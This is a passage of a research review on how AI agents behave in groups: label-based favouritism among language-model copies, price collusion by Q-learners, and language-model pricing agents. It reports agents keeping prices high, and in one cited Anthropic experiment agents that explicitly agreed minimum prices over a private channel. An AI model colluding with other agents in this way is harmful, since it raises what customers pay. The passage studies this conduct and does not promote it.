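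Some of the movement did not come from discussion. When the agents answered the survey each round without hearing from one another, the spread among copies of gpt-4.1 grew from 0.47 to 0.60, and the spread among copies of claude-opus-5 fell to 0.14. Without this control, researchers would attribute to discussion changes that the models make on their own. The groups were small and each condition had only three to five runs, but the result held for gpt-4.1 and four other models when the researchers doubled both the number of agents and the number of rounds.

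### What a meaningless label does to copies

Group labels affect language models' answers even when the labels carry no information. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven peers that all gave the same wrong one. Without labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. When the prompt put a model in "Group Blue", the rate rose to 16.4% if the peers were also Blue and fell to 4.2% if they were Green. The experiment comes close to measuring the bias b, although the labels reduced trust in outsiders more than they increased trust in insiders.

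The models were reacting to the label rather than checking the answer, even when this usefully led them to resist a wrong majority. Averaged over this and two other kinds of group, 16.7% of answers followed a wrong majority from the model's own group. That rose to 21.4% when one outsider gave the correct answer. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the label's influence. With Blue and Green, they then followed the wrong majority in 6.7% of answers without labels, 8.0% when the majority was from their own group and 4.8% when it was from the other.

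When agents meet repeatedly, what they have seen their groups do can matter more than the group labels. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put eight copies of a model into two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then tested how the agents shared points with and without this history, using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models.

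When agents could not keep points, the label alone made most of the OpenAI models favour their own group, typically by about 6 points out of 10. When they could keep points, the typical effect fell to about 2. History then had a larger effect than the label on 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, adding 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of them. The favouritism also extended to strangers with the same label.

Chen also replaced the real history with invented histories. When these showed everyone splitting points evenly, favouritism nearly disappeared. When they showed the agents' own group favouring the other group, agents on all 18 models did the same. Most models also preferred an outsider who had been generous to them over a member of their own group who had been stingy.

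The first round can set the pattern for later ones. Copies of gpt-6-astra split the points evenly in the first round, so they saw only even splits and kept making them, in 590 of 592 replies. When given an invented history in which each group favoured itself, the same model favoured its own group by 5.6 points. The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference in context determined whether the groups took sides. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

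The size of these effects depends on wording, especially in smaller models. Rewriting the instructions as plain prose eliminated the effect of history on gpt-4.1-mini, but the effect persisted under all four wordings in the nine stronger models that showed it.

### Model names as group labels

Many working systems mix models from several companies, and an agent's name or message header may reveal which model it runs on. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested how this information affects teams of 9, 12 or 25 agents. A typical team of nine had three copies of each of three models.

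In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In the other, they repeatedly voted to remove a member, which required a two-thirds majority, until only a few remained. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. The team won or lost together, and no agent gained by supporting others of the same family.

The researchers recorded whose votes agents later matched and looked for clusters in this network. They then scored how closely the clusters corresponded to the model families, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). To separate the effect of the label from real differences between the models, they also ran teams in which every agent had a false label.

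| Labels the agents saw | Grouping compared with the clusters | Leader election | Removal game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True family | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True | True family | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| False | Label shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| False | True family | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

When the agents could not see labels, real differences between the models produced almost no clustering. False labels led the agents to form groups that matched the labels much better than the actual models. With false labels, the groups matched the true model families best in teams of four, three and two, where the shuffling forced all copies of one model to share the same false label. Colour names such as "teal" and "coral" also split the teams, so company reputations cannot be the main cause.

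The splits made cooperation slower and less successful. On average, teams with true labels needed 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. Success fell most in the removal game, where 12-agent teams with labels succeeded only 61% as often as those without.

Agents may prefer candidates who share their label out of group loyalty, or because they are trying to coordinate. When an election has no right choice, agents look for anything that might help them agree, and a shared label is one of the few features they can see. This could produce several rival candidates as agents favor their own labels. Coordination is a less convincing explanation for a further test, although those teams also had to elect a leader. The leader's answer to a difficult science question became the team's answer, and the labels still split the teams and lowered their success by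 about a tenth.

### Hiding labels from agents

Del Giudice and colleagues propose that agents see only descriptions of abilities relevant to the task. The software that coordinates them would keep the model names for assigning work, finding faults and holding providers accountable. In a related study, *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed the marks that told debating agents which answers were their own and which came from a peer. This made the debates more trustworthy. When the marks remained, distortions accumulated over longer debates and could grow with the number of peers.

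Removing group labels late may not end favouritism, because agents remember who belonged to which group. In Chen's experiments, favouritism survived when only the labels were removed, but it fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models when Chen also renamed the candidates. A system that has already split may therefore need new aliases or a cleared memory.

Hiding labels also cannot prevent the camps that Caticha and colleagues found forming without any group bias, because those camps depend only on who agrees with whom. Hiding labels could also remove useful information if one model really is less reliable on a task, so the descriptions of abilities matter.

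To apply this remedy, a team can hide only the tags that several agents share and keep the unique identifiers that help copies take different roles. In Del Giudice and colleagues' work, agents without family labels could still address and vote for one another individually.

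## How simple learning algorithms come to keep prices high

In the earlier Bertrand example, undercutting drives two sellers' prices down to the competitive level. But in simulations, pairs of identical Q-learners often end up charging more, although they cannot communicate and nobody has told them to cooperate. If they remember past prices, they can learn to answer a price cut with one of their own. Even without memory, they can keep prices high because both overestimate the profit from high prices.

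Most of this research uses ε-greedy exploration, which is simpler than the softmax rule in the earlier equations. With a small probability ε, the learner picks an action at random. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value, however small its lead.

### Learning to answer a price cut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two sellers with slightly different products, a unit cost of 1 and a choice of 15 prices. The competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged about 1.92. Before each choice, a seller saw both prices from the previous round, which gave 225 possible situations. It kept a separate Q-value for each of its 15 prices in each situation, and its discount factor was 0.95. The sellers chose entirely at random at first, then did so less and less often.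 In the main case, they chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds and 2% of the time after a million.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions and treated learning as complete when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. They measured profit gain on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. The gain was 85% in the main case and between 70% and 90% for all the learning rates and exploration schedules they tried. Rounding the competitive price up to the next available price would have produced a gain of about 12%. The gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

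Although the two sellers had identical settings, they ended up charging the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In 37% they settled on different prices, and in the rest their prices cycled.

To find out why neither seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single round, then let both follow their learned strategies. When the pair had settled on a price of 1.78, the rival responded by dropping to about 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first seller's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again, which looks more like punishment than a drift back to the old price.

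The return to high prices matters because sellers that explore sometimes cut their prices by accident. Under the grim trigger strategy described earlier, one such cut would end cooperation for good. Calvano and colleagues never observed that strategy.

Learning took from about 400,000 to several million rounds, though profits began to rise much earlier. Some critics consider Q-learning too slow to be a realistic threat. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) replies that designers can speed up learning without building knowledge of the market into the algorithm.

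### High prices without memory

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how Q-learners can cooperate without remembering earlier rounds. In their prisoner's dilemma, two agents each have $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally. With g = 1.8, each agent gets $3.60 if both contribute (cooperate) and $2 if both keep their money (defect). If only one contributes, it gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Defecting therefore pays $0.20 more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does.

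Suppose ε is 0.1, so that in 5% of rounds each agent takes the action it currently rates lower. The table shows the average immediate reward for each action. Expected future rewards add the same amount to both.

| Action that both agents currently prefer | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting | Estimate that each agent updates in 95% of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | 3.51 | 3.71 | Cooperating |
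| Defecting | 1.89 | 2.09 | Defecting |

While both agents cooperate, their occasional defections earn a high reward, so each agent's estimate for defecting slowly rises above its estimate for cooperating. This happens to one agent first, and it starts to defect. The other now receives only 1.8 for cooperating, so its estimate for cooperating falls and it soon defects too.

Both then earn about 2 for defecting, and their estimate of its value drops quickly because they update it in nearly every round. They rarely try cooperating, so their estimate for cooperating stays close to the 3.51 they learned when both were cooperating. Before long, the estimate for cooperating is the higher one again, and both agents go back to cooperating.

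Each agent compares the value of cooperating with a cooperator to the value of defecting against a defector. It seldom learns how low the reward is for cooperating with a defector, because the two agents switch actions at nearly the same time. The agents explore independently, but their rewards depend on each other's actions, so their estimates rise and fall together. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link spontaneous coupling.

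In the continuous-time version of the model, the cycle can persist only if ε is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). This limit is 67% for g = 1.8 and 18% for g = 1.2. Simulations typically set ε to 10% or less. Below the limit, the initial estimates determine whether the pair enters the cycle or settles on defection. With g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, the model implies that a pair in the cycle prefers cooperating about 99% of the time.

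The same mechanism can keep prices high. In another of Banchio and Mantegazza's examples, two sellers with no costs can each charge 0.5 or 2. Each earns 1 if both charge 2 and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. A seller that undercuts earns 1.25 and leaves its rival with nothing, so charging 0.5 is always better. Q-learners can still settle on 2, because they learned the value of the high price while both were charging it.

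### Why updating every estimate prevents the error

Spontaneous coupling disappears if an agent updates all its estimates at the same speed. It can do this by calculating, after each round, what the other action would have earned against the opponent's actual move, and then updating both estimates. This is called synchronous updating. An ordinary Q-learner updates asynchronously.

In the game above, defecting would have earned 0.2 more in every round, so the gap between the two estimates moves towards 0.2 in favour of defecting. At a learning rate of 0.05, the estimate for cooperating loses even a 1-point lead after 35 rounds and never regains it. Kianercy and Galstyan's equations also update both Q-values at every step, which helps explain why they give the prisoner's dilemma only one outcome.

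Banchio and Mantegazza prove that if one action in a game is always best, a learner of this kind finds it, whatever algorithms its opponents use. One such learner is therefore enough to break the coupling in the prisoner's dilemma. It learns to defect, and an ordinary Q-learner that keeps exploring against a steady defector will learn to defect too.

To update synchronously, a seller has to know its rival's price and how many customers it would have had at every other price. Whether this remedy works also depends on the game. Xu and Zhao (2024) prove in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* that synchronous updating leads to the competitive price when two sellers offer the same product. They also cite a study by Decarolis and colleagues in which synchronous updating made bidders compete less in an auction with several equilibria.

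### Disagreement over what counts as collusion

Calvano and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Collusion, Genuine and Spurious* that high prices amount to collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains them. Sellers without memory cannot collude in this sense. Banchio and Mantegazza count spontaneous coupling as collusion, and it also qualifies under the broader definition that Fish and colleagues use. Customers pay more either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Synchronous updating corrects a learning error, but it does not remove the incentive to keep prices high when each seller can punish the other's price cuts.

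In *Less than meets the eye*, Lambin (2024) argues that the high prices Calvano and colleagues found also come from a learning error. Early on, each seller estimates how well its prices work against a rival that is experimenting too. Both then experiment less, but the old estimates persist, and neither discovers that it could gain by undercutting the other. According to Lambin, the apparent punishments are a by-product of the same process and do not cause the high prices.

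Calvano and colleagues report that sellers without memory in their market earn profits only slightly above what rounding would produce, whereas Lambin reports prices above the competitive level for such sellers in the same market. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) gives Lambin some support. In a very similar market, sellers without memory also earned clearly more than the competitive profit, although they explored at a constant rate instead of gradually stopping.

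Calvano and colleagues' experiments with forced price cuts are still good evidence that a seller usually cannot gain by undercutting once learning is over. They are weaker evidence that punishment raised the prices. Harsher punishment was strongly correlated with larger profit gains (0.76), but the same learning process could have produced both.

When sellers explore a lot, high profits can be mistaken for collusion. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), sellers without memory became less collusive as they explored more, but at very high exploration rates their measured collusion rose again because they often picked high prices at random.

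### Why the high prices should eventually collapse

In their continuous-time analysis, Banchio and Mantegazza assume learning steps so small that luck averages out, and they focus on agents that start with the same estimates. In this model, such agents stay identical forever, as in the earlier softmax equations. Xu and Zhao object that real Q-learners respond to each actual reward, so their estimates drift apart. The two learners may stay nearly symmetric for a long time, but once they become asymmetric enough to reach the competitive outcome, they can hardly leave it.

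In the August 2026 version of their paper, they prove this for two ε-greedy sellers without memory, in a market where the cheaper seller makes all the sales. Sellers that never explore can stay at any shared price indefinitely, but sellers that keep exploring, even very rarely, spend almost all of the long run at the competitive price. This is because a single experiment can move them away from any higher price, while leaving the competitive state takes at least two simultaneous experiments. If each seller experiments once in 1,000 rounds, both experiment in the same round only about once in a million rounds.

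Xu and Zhao's result applies when the learning rate is fixed and exploration is very rare, whereas Banchio and Mantegazza's continuous-time model keeps exploration fixed and makes the learning rate very small. In that model, less exploration leads to more cooperation. When Xu and Zhao tested this in the prisoner's dilemma by cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.00001, cooperation instead became rarer for g up to 1.6.

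The proof does not cover softmax exploration. Xu and Zhao cite work by Dolgopolov showing that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can be stable in the long run under that rule.

### A random walk towards the competitive price

High prices persist in so many simulations that, if they are bound to collapse, their persistence needs an explanation. Xu and Zhao found that sellers undercut each other step by step but often stop before they reach the competitive price, because their estimates for low prices are too high.

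Suppose two sellers split a market worth 1 and both charge 1. Each earns 0.5 per round, so with a discount factor of 0.9, that price has a Q-value of 5. One seller then tries a price of 0.1 and wins the whole market, but earns only 0.1. The Q-learning update adds 90% of the seller's best current Q-value to that profit, so the estimate for the low price moves towards 0.1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6, even though always charging 0.1 would be worth only 1.

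Later, when undercutting has lowered the estimates for other prices, the seller may switch to this overrated price. It then earns less than estimated, and both sellers jump back to higher prices. Each episode lowers the inflated estimate and brings the pair closer to the competitive state. But further experiments with unprofitable prices inflate the estimates again and move the pair away from that state.

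Xu and Zhao therefore describe learning as a random walk, in which each experiment moves the pair one step forward, one step back or not at all. The table gives the average number of experiments needed to reach the competitive state, calculated from their formula for two invented sets of probabilities.

| Steps to the competitive state | 30% forward, 20% back | 20% forward, 30% back |
|---|---|---|
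| 20 | 180 | about 100,000 |
| 40 | 380 | about 330 million |

Doubling the distance roughly doubles the time when forward steps are more common, but multiplies it by thousands when backward steps are more common.

A higher discount factor δ makes the walk longer because the part of each update that reflects actual rewards is proportional to α(1 − δ), where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.15, this product falls from 0.075 at δ = 0.5 to 0.0075 at δ = 0.95. A higher δ also makes backward steps more likely because the inflating part of the update grows with αδ. Together, these effects make the time to reach the competitive price grow faster than exponentially as δ rises. High prices can therefore outlast any practical simulation even though they are unstable in theory.

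### Which differences between agents break collusion

Preventing just one of the two sellers from experimenting with unprofitable prices makes steps toward the competitive price more common, and the pair reaches it in a manageable time. The simplest way to do this is to stop one seller from exploring at all. That seller then updates only its estimate for the price it is charging. When its rival undercuts it, that estimate falls until another price looks better, and no later experiment inflates the estimates for the prices it has abandoned. Eventually it settles on the competitive price, and the rival, which is still exploring, learns to charge the same.

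A seller that enters an established market can create this difference without anyone planning it. Xu and Zhao describe a study by Lambin in which the incumbent explored only before a second seller arrived, and only the newcomer explored afterward. Prices then converged to the competitive level. Two identical algorithms can thus keep prices high if they learn at the same time but compete if one has finished learning before the other starts.

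Conjeaud proves a similar result for a range of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and price competition. Two agents without memory can cooperate forever if neither explores. If only one explores, however rarely, both end up preferring the competitive action, though this may take a very long time.

The agent that still explores earns slightly less than the other. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if it explores at a rate of 0.1, it cooperates by accident in 5% of rounds and earns 1.99 on average, while the other earns 2.09.

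When both agents explore, unequal rates have a more gradual effect. In Conjeaud's simulations of the same prisoner's dilemma, spontaneous coupling was typically less likely when the two rates were very different. The agent that explored more discovered sooner that defecting brought a higher reward, and it exploited the other agent until that agent also defected. These one-sided phases lasted longer when the gap between the rates was larger. They displaced periods of joint cooperation, which became shorter whenever either agent explored more.

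Firms have some incentive to create such differences themselves, since each could gain by having its algorithm explore more than its rival's. Conjeaud lets the owners choose their exploration rates and finds that this weakens collusion but does not end it. An owner that raises its rate too far loses the cooperation it was trying to exploit. In every equilibrium, both owners earn more than the competitive payoff.

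Differences in the sellers' costs have much less effect. When Calvano and colleagues lowered one seller's cost from 1 to 0.5, the profit gain fell from 85% to 76%, and at a cost of 0.25 it was still 71%. The sellers coordinated about as well as before, but on prices that favoured the less efficient one. To maximise their joint profit, they would have had to shift sales to the seller with lower costs, which had no way to compensate its rival. Differences in demand had similar effects.

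A new partner disrupts collusion only temporarily. When Calvano and colleagues paired sellers that had trained with different rivals, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each seller had learned to coordinate with one particular rival. The gain then rose almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Pairing different kinds of algorithm may be more disruptive. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that a trained Q-learner and a language-model agent never sustained collusion in 20 runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

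Some differences between sellers can even raise prices. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites Brown and MacKay's finding that prices can be higher when one firm's software updates them more often than the other's. The paper's own results also suggest that unequal pricing technology can increase collusion.

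## How prompts and differences between firms change collusion among language-model agents

Language-model agents can learn to keep prices high within a few dozen rounds, whereas a Q-learner needs hundreds of thousands. They are faster because they start with general knowledge about markets and respond to whatever is in their context. Their prices therefore depend on how the owner words the instructions and what data the agent sees.

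### A few lines in a shared prompt

Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' market (unit cost 1, competitive price about 1.47, monopoly price about 1.92). Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, an agent saw the prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. The agents did not know the demand formula or that their rival was a program, and they could communicate only through their prices.

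The two prompts, used in different runs, both made long-run profit the top priority. The profit prompt repeated this goal and warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The sales prompt encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

Across 21 runs each, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Prices under the sales prompt averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. The profit prompt led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits close to a monopolist's.

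When the researchers asked agents with each prompt 20 times whether a lower price would sell more, the agents always said yes. The sales prompt gave them no new knowledge, but its wording seems to have changed which facts they acted on. Wording had a similar effect in an auction with two bidders. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that higher bids win more often.

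The prompt's wording also affects prices in at least one other model, though the price level differs. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The average price was above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit prompt but only 29% with the sales prompt. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran the profit prompt on the newer GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79. This confirms that high prices persist in a newer model, but they did not run the sales prompt on it, so the result does not show whether the gap between the prompts persists too.

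### Do worries about price wars raise prices?

The agents' written plans suggested that trying to avoid price wars may have affected their prices. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans mentioned a price war, but nearly all of these were about avoiding one, and 60% of the 239 came from agents with the profit prompt. This is only a correlation, since the prompt could have changed both the plans and the prices.

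To test the cause, Fish and colleagues developed a method they call implantation. They rewound each of the 42 runs to the start of every round from 2 to 13. They then replaced one agent's plan with a single sentence, such as a warning against price drops that could start a price war, deleted its insights, and let it choose a price again. Doing this for each agent with three such sentences gave 3,024 new prices, which were on average 0.039 higher than the originals. When the implanted sentence recommended undercutting instead, prices were 0.038 lower. The researchers deleted the insights in both tests, so the deletion cannot explain the opposite effects.

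The price-war sentences raised prices by 0.058 with the sales prompt but only 0.020 with the profit prompt, as expected if agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars. These effects are small compared with the 0.22 gap between the sales prompt's average price and the competitive price, but they come from one sentence and one early decision, and could accumulate over a run. Worry about price wars is therefore probably one of several causes of high prices.

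The price wars were mild. When one seller cut its price by 0.10, a rival with the profit prompt cut its own by about 0.01 in the next round, and a rival with the sales prompt by about 0.002. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners responded far more sharply, but to price cuts that the researchers had forced. The language-model figures are averages over ordinary play, so a large, sudden cut might have provoked a stronger response.

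Fish and colleagues also tried to make the agents care less about the future by changing the sales prompt to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. Over 12 runs, the average price hardly moved, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the agents think about it more.

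### Why patience matters, and what happens when one seller lacks it

In theory, patience should matter a great deal. Take the earlier example in which two sellers charging 20 each earn 500 per round, and one that undercuts to 19 earns 900 once. Suppose its rival then charges the cost price of 10 forever, so that neither earns anything more. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the price at 20 is worth 500 + 500δ + 500δ² + …, or 500/(1 − δ), while undercutting is worth 900. A seller therefore gains nothing by undercutting if

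δ ≥ (undercutting profit − collusive profit) / (undercutting profit − competitive profit)

which here is 400/900, or about 0.44. At δ = 0.95, keeping the price is worth 10,000. At δ = 0, when only the current round counts, it is worth 500 and undercutting is better. The condition has to hold for both sellers, because either one can end the collusion.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tests this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model, in the same market that Fish and colleagues used. Each agent's prompt stated its discount factor, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one. The researchers ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, and stopped a run early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. The lift in the table is the percentage by which the average price exceeded the competitive price.

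| Pair of sellers | Average price | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Both patient, 32 billion and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% |

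An explicit discount factor of zero had a large effect, whereas Fish and colleagues' vaguer instruction had none. But in theory a single short-sighted seller should bring prices down to the competitive level, and in the experiment they fell only about halfway. One likely reason is that the more expensive seller in this market keeps some customers. In a typical run, the patient agent held its price at about 1.65. Under the market's demand formula, a seller that cares only about the current round then earns most by charging about 1.55, which is still above the competitive price. The short-sighted agent charged 1.60. Prices can therefore stay partly above the competitive level without any cooperation from the short-sighted seller.

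Unequal data weakens collusion by making undercutting safer. If a rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ, the threshold in the example becomes 400/(400 + 500ρ). This is 0.44 when the rival notices every cut, 0.62 when it notices half, and 0.89 when it notices one in ten. In a typical run, the agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60. The better-informed agent tried 1.65, got no response, and settled on 1.55 to take some of its rival's customers.

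The Q-learner disrupted collusion because its price kept jumping no matter what the language-model agent did, and that agent lowered its own price to avoid losing customers. For these pairs, the table gives the lower of the two prices in the last round, which slightly exaggerates how competitive the pairs were.

A difference in model size hardly affected prices, perhaps because it changes neither the sellers' goals nor their information. But the agents took longer, averaging 458 rounds instead of 195. In a typical run, the larger model held its price fairly steady while the smaller one tried different prices and eventually settled near it. The larger model then priced slightly below the smaller one, at about 1.75 compared with 1.80.

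The researchers repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5-mini, using five runs for each condition. Differences between the agents again lowered prices, but from a much higher starting point. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average. Prices fell to 2.00 when one agent was short-sighted and to 2.09 when one had less data, both still above the monopoly price.

### Three, four and five sellers

Adding sellers, all patient copies of the same model, slowed agreement but did not steadily lower prices. The study measures every price lift against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join, so the table also gives the lift over the competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated from the same demand formula.

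| Sellers | Average price | Lift over 1.47 | Competitive price for this number | Lift over that price | Average rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | never within 1,000 |

On the corrected measure, four sellers colluded about as much as two. Three sellers reached a price of 2.00, exactly what a monopolist owning all three firms would charge. But 2.00 is also a round number, so several agents could easily pick it independently. Even with five sellers, the lowest final price averaged 15% above the competitive level.

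The five sellers probably failed to settle because they struggled to find a common price. The test was also stricter with five sellers, because all five prices had to stay within 5% of one another. Lack of patience does not explain the failure. If five sellers shared the market in the earlier example, each would earn 200 and an undercutter 900, so a discount factor of 0.78 would be enough to prevent undercutting, and these agents had 0.95.

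Communication can solve that problem. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents. Each was told to maximise its own profit, and all paid the same wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

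When the agents could not communicate directly, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic also describes this as collusion, but does not report how high the prices were. Sellers of the same product would also charge identical prices if they were competing, so the matching alone is weaker evidence of collusion than the written agreements.

### Markets that mix several companies' models

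Competing firms may well buy their pricing agents from different AI companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated this with four sellers running on cheap models from four providers, set to minimal reasoning. Lee used a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' profit prompt and tested 11 combinations of models, each in 20 runs of 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. As in the previous section, a profit gain of 0% means the competitive profit and 100% the monopoly profit.

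| Models running the four sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
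| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

Profits in the all-GPT market were low because most runs drifted to prices so high that many customers stopped buying, not because of competition. An investigator who looked only at profits would miss that customers were paying more than a monopolist would have charged.

Mixing models did not reduce collusion in general. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The outcome depended more on which models took part. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models almost stopped changing them. Markets with Gemini therefore tended to settle at higher prices, and the other agent settled there too if it also tended to stop adjusting. GPT agents never stopped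 adjusting, so two of them were enough to keep prices changing in most markets.

After Lee corrected for multiple comparisons, only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than comparable single-model markets, and only on one of the two tests. The evidence for Gemini's role therefore comes from the overall pattern and the pricing records. Other versions of these models may rank differently.

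A firm can profit by charging less than a rival whose agent keeps prices high. When two Gemini sellers competed with two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That small difference gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 87%, compared with 59% for Gemini. Fish and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave one GPT-4 agent the profit prompt and the other the sales prompt. Both agents priced above the competitive level, but the one with the sales prompt charged less and earned more.

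When a rival undercut them after round 30, Gemini agents lowered their own prices in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude agents only 18%. In the theory of patience, sellers hold their prices because they expect punishment for a cut. Here, prices stayed high with little punishment, which suggests that the agents settled into a habit and seldom tested whether undercutting would be profitable.

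These results conflict with *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* on several points. That study recommends using a variety of pricing algorithms to protect against collusion, but Lee found that some mixtures of models colluded more than the same models did in single-model markets. In the earlier study's typical run with a large and a small model, the leader ended up with the lower price and took extra customers, whereas the leader in Lee's markets earned less than its followers. Four sellers on one model settled at 1.63 in the earlier study, while Lee's four Claude agents averaged 1.91.

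The disagreement is partly about what "different" means. A short-sighted goal or missing price data directly changes a seller's incentive to hold its price. A model from a different provider may have the same goal and data, and differ only in the price it tends to start at and when it stops adjusting. This second kind of difference could increase or reduce collusion, with no predictable pattern.

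### What the agent sees and how often it acts

The same kind of model can also produce high or competitive prices depending on the software around it. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two set-ups in a market where the cheaper seller makes all the sales. In the first, which resembled Fish and colleagues' design, the agent chose a price every round after seeing all past prices, including its rival's. In the second, it saw only a summary of past results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, chose the probabilities the software used to draw each price.

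Two agents with the first set-up kept prices well above cost, even though either could have won the whole market by undercutting the other slightly. Two agents with the second set-up quickly moved to near-competitive prices.

To find out which change mattered, the researchers altered one feature at a time in the market with differentiated products and ran each version five times. Prices stayed high when the agents chose probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history had the largest effects. The agents discussed the rival in 96–99% of their notes when they had full histories and could see its prices, compared with 3–6% when the history was summarised and the rival's prices were hidden. Results varied widely between runs, so the ranking of the changes is more reliable than the exact size of their effects.

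This agrees with the finding that unequal data weakens collusion, but agents using different algorithms can still collude. In one run, a language-model agent with full histories faced a simple rule that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after failing to sell. The agent matched the rule's price from the third round. A tie counted as a sale for both, so the rule kept raising its price and the agent followed. They reached the maximum allowed price in round 21 and stayed there. Pairing a language model with a different algorithm therefore disrupts collusion only if the other algorithm's prices are hard to follow.

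Firms may adopt these agents even if they don't lead to collusion. Over 2,000 rounds, agents with the summary set-up earned 71–72% of all profits against each of four standard learning algorithms, in ten runs per opponent. They did this mainly by undercutting the slower learners, which can need hundreds of thousands of rounds or more to settle. Agents with the full-history set-up did less well against algorithms that work out what every possible price would have earned. One such algorithm kept its price a step or two below the agent's and took 71% of the profits over 300 rounds.

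If many firms adopt language-model agents for this reason, the agents will increasingly face one another. When Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw full histories with one that could not see its rival's prices, the first sometimes held a high price while the second learned to sell just below it. The first occasionally cut its price to win customers, then raised it again. Prices in such a market never settle, but both can stay above cost throughout.

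### Collusion that outlasts its reward

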